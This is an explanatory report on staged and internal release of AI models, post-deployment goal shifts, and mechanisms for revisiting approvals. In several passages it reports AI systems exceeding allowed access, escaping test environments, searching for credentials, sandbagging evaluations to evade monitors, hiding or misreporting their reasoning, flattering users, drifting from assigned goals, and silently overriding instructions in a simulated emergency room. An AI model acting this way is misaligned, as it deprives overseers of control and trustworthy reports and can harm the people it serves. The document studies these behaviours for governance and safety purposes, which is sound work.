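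GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, followed on 5 November. OpenAI offered it first to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to everyone in that tier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI still restricts their requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and by default it accepts API requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

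OpenAI learned over the summer that its cyber models might attack systems outside their task, so it tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would exploit a tempting service that was out of bounds. Without special safety instructions, the model did so in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This large improvement may partly reflect practice on similar situations, because the test imitated the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's training included a simulation of the same event, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Even at a rate of 0.07%, a million such situations in customers' use would lead to about 700 violations.

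OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber on its own systems, including those it uses to train models. In controlled tests, agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions, so the model's dangerous ability helped it contain later models.

OpenAI's researchers also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, so one round of testing by defenders had left many for a stronger model to find. Most of OpenAI's results lack independent verification, but Mozilla rated the 81 flaws as serious and has released fixes for many of them.

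### What learning first is worth

An example with invented numbers helps show when a trial is worthwhile. A model has a 0.8 probability of being safe. Releasing it to everyone gains 10 if it is safe and loses 60 if it is not. The expected value of an immediate full release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the developer should not do it.

The developer could instead begin with a trial for a small group. The trial brings a benefit of 2 whether or not the model is safe. If the model is unsafe, the trial causes a loss of 3, much less than the 60 from a full release, because few people have access. If the model is safe, a later full release brings the remaining benefit of 8.

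If the trial always reveals danger, the developer never releases an unsafe model. The trial gains 2, its expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the expected gain from the later release is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The net expected gain is 7.8, close to the 8 that a developer would expect if it knew in advance whether the model was safe.

If the trial misses half the unsafe cases, there is a 0.1 chance that the developer releases an unsafe model and loses 60. This lowers the plan's expected value by 6, from 7.8 to 1.8. At a miss rate of 65%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.65 × 60 = 7.8, so the plan's expected value is zero.

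| Unsafe cases the trial misses | Full release after a trial that finds no danger | Trial only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 65% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | −4.2 | 1.4 |

The last column is for a developer that never goes beyond the trial to a full release. It gains 2 and has an expected cost of 0.6, whatever the trial reveals. This becomes the better plan once the miss rate exceeds about 53%, so a developer with a poor test should keep access limited even if the trial has gone smoothly. If the trial could not detect anything, following it with a full release would be slightly worse than skipping the trial.

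The miss rate is hard to know, and it differs between dangers. A trial with vetted defenders reveals little about how criminals would use the model, so for that risk developers depend on testers who act as attackers. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not seeing it. After a general release, with a million tasks a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

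Some models might also behave well in a trial because they recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found this under adversarial instructions and not in normal use, but it is a reason to assume a higher miss rate for more capable models.

The 7.8 in the example also depends on the company always stopping after a bad trial. A company that has announced a launch date or signed up customers has reasons to explain away a bad trial. It can still act on what it learns, as OpenAI did when it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release.

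### Weights that nobody can recall

Staging works partly because a developer can keep monitoring the model after each step and reverse the release if necessary. Suppose the developer could shut down an online service quickly enough to reduce the loss from an unsafe model from 60 to 20. An immediate full release would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A good trial would still be better, but releasing without one would no longer be reckless. With open weights, users keep their copies, so the loss stays at 60 and the expected value at −4.

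An online trial also tests the model with the developer's filters and monitoring, which do not come with downloaded weights. A year of safe online use may therefore be poor evidence that releasing the weights would be safe, even if it is good evidence about the service.

That is why DeepSeek judges the two separately. According to Exame, it wrote in its December 2026 policy that the question is more often through which channel and on what terms to release a model, and seldom whether to release it. Developers that want to publish a model's weights can offer it online first to learn about its mistakes and popular uses, but they also have to test it without the protections before publishing the weights.

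Developers can still release open weights in stages, smallest model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This gives others time to prepare, for example by building tools to detect machine-written text. But if the smaller models lack the dangerous capability, releasing them reveals little about the largest one.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that cannot make a model safe enough for outsiders could use it only internally. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this option in November 2026, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

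The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Their claim that executives might put profit before safety is a fear about future decisions, and the story gives no example. But two dozen sources is a large number for such a story, and the companies did not dispute the main concern in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

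The argument for keeping a model internal is that criminals cannot use a model that outsiders cannot reach. The public could still get some of the benefits. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it. Business Today describes another proposal, in which companies would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics instead of releasing a model's full capabilities.

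Limiting a model's release protects against misuse by outsiders but not against a model that causes harm on its own. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Decoder reports that during internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. In another incident, it searched running programs for login details. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were also unreleased.

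Internal use even removes some protections. A company's own staff may work with versions that refuse fewer requests, and may give those versions access to valuable code and computing power. Fewer people see how the model behaves, and most of them work for the company that wants to keep using it. The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. If so, an internal trial could miss many unsafe cases, even if the team is very cautious.

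Independent observers can help when few outsiders have access to a model. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This lets outsiders examine models that no customer has used, but doesn't give them the power to stop the company from using one.

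### When rivals catch up

The time a developer gains by limiting access depends on how long its competitors need to build something similar. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April. In June, 11 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, according to CyberMaterial. These scores come from a single test and the companies reported them separately, but they suggest that Anthropic's lead was short. OpenAI limited access too, giving its model to about 30 partners. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

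A limited release is therefore most useful if defenders can repair their software before attackers get a similar tool. Glasswing's early results are worrying because in May, Anthropic had another 827 serious open-source flaws waiting to go to maintainers who were already behind. Helping more organisations find flaws would not have shortened that queue. Anthropic responded by shifting its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws, which makes better use of the defenders' head start.

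Competition also changes the value of waiting. In the numerical example, suppose a rival's release during the trial cuts the remaining gain from 8 to 4. The plan is still worth 4.6 if the trial always reveals danger, but −1.4 if it misses half the unsafe cases. A developer that expects to lose customers while it waits will be tempted to shorten the trial, which will probably make it miss more unsafe cases. It should improve the trial or keep access limited instead, unless the rival's model is equally dangerous and open to everyone, in which case withholding its own model adds little protection.

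At that point the limits may mainly hurt defenders. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers said the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the protections removed. These researchers would benefit from easier access, but OpenAI's own test supports their complaint about the most advanced requests, of which Sol completed only 2% under Daybreak Blue. A vetted researcher who needs help with those requests has to qualify for Daybreak Red or use something else.

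Developers can't plan these periods well because they know little about one another. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also says it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If companies told one another, or a regulator, how long they were withholding a model and why, each could better judge whether its own delay was achieving anything.

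### Who gets chosen

A developer that limits access also decides who benefits first. Anthropic's choices were defensible. For most of the 150 organisations it added to Glasswing in June, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people, and protecting a widely used program helps everyone who depends on it. But choosing organisations by how many people an attack could affect puts a town's water company or a small hospital with its own software last. Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools.

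Choosing who gets access also has commercial effects. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for the Glasswing participants, after which they would pay five times the price of its previous model, as Mint points out. Customers who have built their security work around a model during a free trial may find it hard to switch, and companies outside the group may face competitors with better-protected products. The developer therefore has a commercial interest in whom it selects, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic chose badly or for profit. The participation of Google, a direct competitor, suggests that the threat was real.

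Deciding what counts as a defensive use also involves a choice. Mint reports that US agencies have long kept some otherwise undiscovered software flaws secret to use against adversaries. When Glasswing's partners repair such a flaw, they protect ordinary users but may also stop a government's cyberweapon from working. Anthropic chose repair, as most software users would want, but an intelligence agency might have chosen differently.

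OpenAI has relied more on users applying for access. It says it aims to put powerful models in the hands of trusted defenders everywhere, and it is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The subsidy helps with the cost, but applicants still need OpenAI's approval, and a small organisation may have nobody with the time or expertise to use the model. Such organisations might gain more if someone else scanned and repaired the software they depend on. OpenAI has begun using some of its computing power to do this free for open-source projects.

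Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also publish its criteria for access and hear appeals from people it turned down, which would be hard for a company to do impartially when the applicant is a competitor or a critic. It would need to move quickly, because taking six months to approve a hospital could use up the whole head start. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whom to admit to their own programmes.

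## How goals shift once a system is in use

A developer that limits access to a system can choose its first users, but not what they will want from it a year later. An approved goal can shift because users bring new tasks, because the organisation running the system extends it or changes how it treats people, or because the system starts to behave as if it had a different aim.

Some of these shifts are improvements, because people learn things in daily use that they could not learn in a trial. The people who approved the system need data to tell good shifts from bad ones, and often one party holds all of it.

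### Users find new uses

Goals usually begin to shift when a system does one task well and the person using it tries it on others. Someone might sign up for a chatbot to tidy a work report, ask it about a rash the next week, and later ask about a quarrel with her sister. The company that built the chatbot doesn't decide any of this, and each message looks ordinary, so it can see the change only by studying usage across many people.

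*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT's consumer plans. Six of its seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI. The study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labelled each message as work or non-work, using some of the earlier conversation as context, so no person read it. The sample excluded business and education accounts, deleted conversations, people who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages.

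| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Work use more than tripled, but other uses grew faster. The shift toward them came mainly from changes within each cohort of users, and less from newcomers with different interests, so OpenAI could not have predicted it just from who was signing up.

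Part of the apparent shift may come from which accounts are in the sample. When an employee's company buys a business account, her work messages leave the sample, and her remaining messages look more personal even if her goals haven't changed. OpenAI acknowledges on its data page, *Signals individual data*, that leaving out business accounts and Codex, its platform for coding and other delegated work, probably understates business and technical use. Codex is growing quickly, according to a report by OpenAI and three universities described in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The consumer figures don't show people moving from asking questions to delegating work. That move brings different risks, because an agent can change files or send messages.

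Later data show the same trend. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports, based on 100,000 conversations, that the work-related share of use on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and personal use in the first quarter was in line with past trends.

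Use of Claude shifted too, but partly for other reasons. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes some of this to students' winter holidays and some to an influx of casual users. The cause matters for a risk assessment because a seasonal drop in coursework will reverse by itself, but if existing users have changed their habits, the developer's picture of them is out of date. In June, Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling and started reporting chat together with Cowork, another of its products, which makes the trend harder to follow from then on.

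People also try more kinds of task the longer they use a system. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the total can't fall.

Sometimes the developer starts the shift by adding a function. OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, and by August its *From asking to doing* (2026) put multimedia use at 7.8% of messages worldwide and above 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In such cases the developer at least knows when the change happens and can assess the new function before releasing it.

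### Risks that came with the new uses

Emotional reliance is the best-known risk to have grown this way. It means depending on a chatbot for comfort so much that it displaces other people or delays proper help. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. But at June 2025 volume, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day.

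The share of messages is also the wrong measure, because reliance develops in one person over weeks. Every reply along the way may be kind and accurate, so a test that checks single answers for harmful content will pass all of them. OpenAI named emotional reliance as something to study in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, but did not add it to its standard pre-release tests until October 2025. That month it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about a million of the 700 million weekly users that Chatterji and colleagues reported for July 2025.

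Health work is a less visible example. OpenAI lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on its consumer plans in early 2026. If a nurse drafts patient notes on her personal account, the hospital has never assessed the tool for that job and may not know she uses it. OpenAI sees health-related messages but doesn't know how the hospital checks its records.

To notice shifts like these, a developer has to compare what people now ask for with what it tested. A growing category of requests that no test covers is a warning, even if nobody has complained. To detect reliance, the developer has to follow individual users over time and look, for example, for people who use the system more and more and begin turning to it about personal distress.

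Only the provider can do this. OpenAI (2026) publishes aggregate figures with added statistical noise, reports only on sufficiently large groups and leaves out people who declare an age under 18. These are sensible privacy protections, but they prevent outside researchers from using the figures to study teenagers or a small group in serious trouble. A hospital can examine the accounts it pays for, but it has no record of the nurse's private one.

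Many new uses should be allowed to continue. Someone who plans meals or practises Spanish with a model sold for office work benefits from it, and a poor answer does her little harm. The case for allowing a new use is weaker if the risk falls on somebody else, such as the nurse's patient, or if the user is unlikely to notice the harm, as with reliance on the model. The developer should then test that use and restrict it if the results are bad, but need not withdraw the model from everybody.

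### How function creep differs from innovation

When an organisation extends a system to new uses, critics often call it function creep. In a 2021 article, *The concept of function creep*, the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines the term as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that transforms the system imperceptibly and is therefore open to dispute.

Innovation and function creep can both transform a system. Koops argues that in function creep, the people responsible do not sufficiently acknowledge the transformation, so the discussion it calls for never happens. An airport that announces a new use for its cameras, explains it and takes objections is innovating, even if many people dislike the result.

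The hospital could gradually expand its use of the sepsis tool. It buys the tool to warn staff about patients who may have sepsis. A manager then uses the number of warnings to forecast how many beds each ward will need, at no extra cost because the hospital has already paid for the system. Next, the board compares how quickly wards respond to warnings, and slower wards get extra training. Finally, the personnel department adds each doctor's response time to annual appraisals.

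Each step is small and has a reason, but together they turn a tool for helping patients into one for judging employees. The doctors would surely have wanted a say if the hospital had proposed this at the start. The last step can also damage the tool's original purpose, because doctors who are appraised on response time have a reason to acknowledge warnings quickly and examine patients later.

Under Koops's definition, it is hard to decide who has to overlook the change. The personnel department knows what it is doing, while the doctors may only learn of the change at their appraisals. It seems best to ask whether the people affected, or someone acting for them, could see the change in time to object.

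### Welfare systems that turned towards control

A system can also keep its official purpose but come to treat people differently over time. Dedyaev (2026) studies this change in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*. Welfare agencies both help people and police them, and Dedyaev mainly asks who bears the loss when the software wrongly flags somebody. The system leans towards support if the agency bears the loss, for instance by helping someone who did not need help, and towards control if the person loses benefits or owes a penalty.

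He reconstructed the histories of six state and county systems from 52 documents, such as court records, audits, budgets and press investigations. He then rated each system at two or three dates on six features, including the quality of appeals, the point at which a human makes a judgement, and the figures the agency uses to justify the system.

| System | What happened | Shift towards control |
|---|---|---|
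| New York, fraud detection in unemployment insurance | The state made a 2020 emergency tool permanent, extended it to another programme and made appeals harder | Yes |
| Michigan, MiDAS, the same field | From 2013 it labelled about 40,000 people as fraudsters automatically | Yes |
| Illinois, assignment of Medicaid patients to health plans | The state extended the scheme to about 80% of recipients. Those who do not reply within 90 days must keep the assigned plan. | Yes |
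| Los Angeles County, homelessness prevention | It offers help to people at risk and imposes no penalties | No |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare risk scores | Its design barely moved in nine years of outside criticism and evaluation | No |
| Washington State, young people leaving foster care | Legislators reinforced its supportive aim in 2018 and 2022 | No |

Dedyaev attributes the shift to what an agency can count. Within a budget year it can report money recovered and fraud detected, but it is much harder to report that a family did not become homeless. Managers who need results therefore strengthen the part of the system that produces numbers. Software then fixes the stricter rule in place, so caseworkers can no longer make exceptions. He calls this a ratchet because, in his account, undoing it takes a court, a new law or a scandal.

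His best evidence comes from New York, where the labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud. When the State Comptroller's auditors asked for proof, the department could not document the figure and refused to give them the data they needed. The auditors had no power to force a change, and a bill to limit the system passed one house of the legislature but never came to a vote in the other.

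The evidence for a general ratchet is weaker. Dedyaev picked the cases because each illustrates part of the mechanism, so we can't infer how often such systems shift from the three out of six that did. He did all the rating himself, though against a published codebook. He acknowledges that systems that caused a fight are much better documented than those that changed quietly. The experimental results for Los Angeles were still unpublished.

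The Michigan case also fits the theory less well than Dedyaev suggests. The state designed MiDAS to detect fraud, and the automatic accusations began in its first year, so the system seems to have been harmful from launch rather than to have become so gradually. Dedyaev contrasts the single decision that switched it on with the nine years it took to reverse, but by his own timeline the automatic accusations ended in 2015. Most of the later effort went into lawsuits, legal reforms and a $20 million settlement approved in 2024. That shows how long victims can wait for compensation, but not that the system was equally hard to switch off. He also attributes both unemployment systems to the pandemic, though MiDAS dates from 2013.

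The Illinois scheme grew through legislation, which anyone could read and oppose, so its growth was hardly imperceptible by Koops's test. New York comes closest to the pattern that worries both writers. Its emergency tool became permanent without outside pressure, and its appeals process got worse while claimants kept the formal right to appeal. For instance, officials presumed claimants guilty and could find fraud without proving intent.

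The comparison with Los Angeles is more persuasive than the ratchet. The county had the same temptations as the others, including combined data from several agencies and a budget under political pressure. But its model can only add someone to a list for help, which leaves a zealous manager little room to make it stricter. Staff also make their judgement before the model's output becomes a decision, and independent researchers evaluate the programme continuously. In Washington, a statute sets the supportive goal, so legislators had a definite goal to return to.

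### Who can see an organisation's shift

Official statements of purpose would have revealed little in these cases, because they stayed the same. Better signals are the proportion of penalties overturned on appeal, the time an appeal takes, how often staff overrule the software, and the figures an agency puts in its budget request. If the hospital begins to report response times to its board and stops reporting deaths from sepsis, its aim has probably changed, even if its written policy is the same.

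An organisation that changes its aim for a system holds most of the information about that change. Courts and legal-aid offices see the people who challenge its decisions, and investigators can sometimes obtain more. An auditor with a right to the data would be in a far better position than New York's auditor. A hospital could set up similar oversight by letting someone outside management, such as a patients' representative, see the tool's records each year.

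Sometimes the extension is a good idea. If the hospital tests the sepsis tool on surgical patients, finds that it detects cases in time and tells the wards what has changed, it should keep the new use, even though its first statement of purpose left those patients out. To distinguish this from creep, it helps to ask whether the organisation would have been willing to announce the extension beforehand, and who would be harmed if the system were wrong in its new role. The answers to both questions count in favour of the surgical extension and against the appraisals.

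### How an update can change what a model is rewarded for

A model can also change while everyone's intentions stay the same. Chatterji and colleagues explain that a developer first trains a model to predict text and then trains it to give good responses, often with a second model that grades them. The developer describes the behaviour it wants in words, but training moves the model towards whatever earns a higher grade.

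OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of it praising foolish plans and agreeing with almost anything. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI explained a few days later that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which until then had kept flattery in check.

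A small change of weights can do this, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the main grader gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. With a weight of 10% on users' ratings, the honest answer scores 7.7 and the flattering one 6.3. With a weight of 40%, the scores are 6.8 and 7.2, so training favours flattery, as it does whenever users' ratings count for more than a third. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

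OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in a comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. Users' approval was poor evidence because it had helped cause the problem. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more often than they had a year earlier. This change in use made the model's shift towards flattery more dangerous, and some of the ratings presumably came from people who wanted comfort.

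Developers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Neumann and colleagues report that providers can rewrite system prompts at short notice and often do so as a quick fix. A customer who cannot see the prompt may notice only that the model now answers differently.

Only the developer can see the reward weights and the results of its internal tests, but anyone can test the model's behaviour. A researcher could ask it the same 500 questions, each containing a false claim, before and after every update. If it agreed with the claim 50 times before an update and 80 times after, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. A customer such as a hospital could do the same with questions from its own work, if the developer announces updates or lets customers stay on the old version for a while.

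An update that makes a model warmer or more willing to help may well be worth keeping, but the evidence for that has to come from something the new reward does not influence, such as whether answers are correct, or whether people who followed the advice were glad a month later. Users' immediate approval is not enough. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company gave paying subscribers the old model back. The protests show that these users valued GPT-4o, but they may also show how attached some of them had become.

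### Goal drift during a long task

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can also move away from its instructions during a single job, without any update. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift. They measure it by the agent's behavior and make no claim about its internal workings.

In their experiment, the agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares fell into two groups, one suited to each goal, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was serving. The researchers first ran the agent without interference to get a baseline. If it put 80% of its money into the right shares in that run and 60% in a later one, its drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

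Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one test, the agent was told either to pursue profit or to cut emissions. It then traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving emails from unhappy investors and news about successful rivals. These messages gave reasons to pursue the other goal but contained no orders to adopt it. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

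The first result may be less worrying than it seems, because the test partly measured how the models filled a gap in their instructions. Human fund managers are supposed to pay attention to investors' worries, and an instruction only to maximise profits leaves unclear whether investors' wishes count. The size of the improvement supports this reading, since one firmer passage would be unlikely to fix a model that could not keep pursuing a goal.

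In a second test, whose results were harder to explain away, the researchers told the agent that its real goal was to cut emissions, but that it should first pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, sell its high-emission shares and return to its real goal. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (roughly 70,000 words). Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the real goal almost perfectly even after the longest phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, and all four models did worse after longer temporary phases.

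Drift was usually greater through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right shares after the switch but kept the old ones. Checking only its new decisions would have missed this.

To find out why agents drifted, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers kept the conversation but replaced the agent's own replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of those replies. They concluded that agents increasingly copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

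### Agents that inherit drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had these models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a job and showed them its record of bad decisions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | Every newer model kept to its goal. GPT-4o mini drifted. |
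| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held to the goal. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini made the drift worse. |
| Taking over after a 32-quarter temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the real goal within 10 quarters. |
| New instructions after 15 quarters of the model's own work | Qwen3 and the standard Claude kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Claude that reasons before answering. |

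The second and third rows describe a common arrangement, in which companies give routine work to a cheap model and switch to a better one when the work gets difficult, or replace a model halfway through a project. Here the stronger model often continued its predecessor's mistakes, though companies would expect it to correct them.

The last row is relevant to anyone who wants to correct an agent's goal. The researchers rewrote the original instructions without telling the models, so a model had to notice the new text above a long record of contrary behaviour. Some models did not adopt the new goal. An organisation that changes an agent's goal should therefore probably start a fresh session instead of editing the old one, though the study did not compare the two.

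Both experiments used simulated funds with two opposed goals and unusually persistent pressure. Arike and colleagues say that few real agents would face such stark conditions, and that their test was already too easy for their best model. Menon and colleagues ran each trading test only ten times. The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, and most of the newer ones resisted simple pressure. The exact scores therefore matter less than the two situations that still caused trouble, a change of goal partway through and a bad record to continue from.

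Asking an agent what its goal is can reveal drift, but not always. In the 2025 experiments this worked fairly well, because agents that had drifted more also tended to state the wrong goal. In the 2026 study, however, several models identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it, mostly because they did not sell what they already held. It is more reliable to compare the whole state of the work with the instructions at regular intervals. For the flaw-finding model, this would mean checking which systems it has examined and which it has left alone, as well as the latest entries in its log.

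The organisation running an agent usually has the record of what it did, if anyone kept one, while the developer may see only fragments of a customer's work. With updates, the developer is the one with the fuller record. A bank that deletes its agents' logs after a week to save money could not establish when one of them began to drift from its assigned goal.

An agent that departs from its instructions may occasionally be right. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the instructions told the agent to put insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients who had waited too long put pressure on the agent to drift. Under the scoring rule, treating the sickest first counted as drift. Most doctors would say the agent had found the better goal, and a hospital that learned of it should change the instruction. But if the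 agent reorders the queue silently, the hospital may never learn that patients were dying because of its instruction, and the next agent will receive the same one. An agent that stops and reports the conflict gives the hospital the chance to correct the instruction.

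## Revising the decision after release

An organisation that learns of a problem with a system it has approved can act on it only if it has arranged how to do so. Reopening an approval takes four things:

1. Monitoring. Someone collects evidence about how the system performs and what people use it for.
2. A trigger. An event, a figure or a date, chosen beforehand, obliges the organisation to reconsider.
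3. A new assessment. Someone judges the system in its present form and its present use, preferably not the person who approved it.
4. Power. Someone can restrict the system, change it or withdraw it.

A hospital could count the septic patients its tool misses each month and review the tool's approval if there are more than five. A doctor from another department could do the review and have the power to switch the tool off. If one of these parts is missing, the others achieve little. New York's auditors, for instance, could not force any change to the state's fraud software.

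Rules that can be revised often don't specify what should prompt a revision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared four sets of AI rules from the United States, China and the EU. All four can change over time, but none specifies what information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before it took a use off its high-risk list. The paper does not treat this as necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency. That defence is weaker for a single system with a written purpose, because a hospital using such a system, for example, knows fairly well what failure would look like.

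### The EU AI Act after release

Once the Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone may have died as a result.

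The main trigger for a new assessment is a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the purpose the assessment covered. The system must then go through a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

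In Ferrario's example, a provider had licensed an emergency triage tool to twelve institutions, and engineers at one hospital changed their copy through an interface the provider did not oversee. An auditor would have to distinguish the provider's retraining, which might affect every customer, from the engineers' changes, which affected only their hospital.

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer or anyone else takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that version. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

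The rule is fair because it puts the burden on whoever chose the new purpose, but that party is often poorly equipped to meet it. For example, a hospital that becomes a provider has to document how the model was trained, even though it may never have seen the training data.

National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system was previously approved and meets every requirement.

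### New purposes for old data

An organisation can break data protection law by changing its purpose even if it leaves the software alone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. If the people concerned have not consented to the new purpose and no law provides for it, the organisation must consider five factors:

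- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with particular caution about health and criminal records
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

If the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the organisation can rely on its original legal basis, but it must tell people before it starts. If the purposes are incompatible, it needs consent or a law that permits the new use. The GDPR does not specify how to weight the factors for judging compatibility, and the organisation assesses its own case. A regulator might review that assessment only after a complaint, and people are unlikely to complain about a new use they never heard about.

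### Changes approved in advance

Requiring approval for every change to a medical device would discourage manufacturers from improving their software. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed it to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new authorisation.

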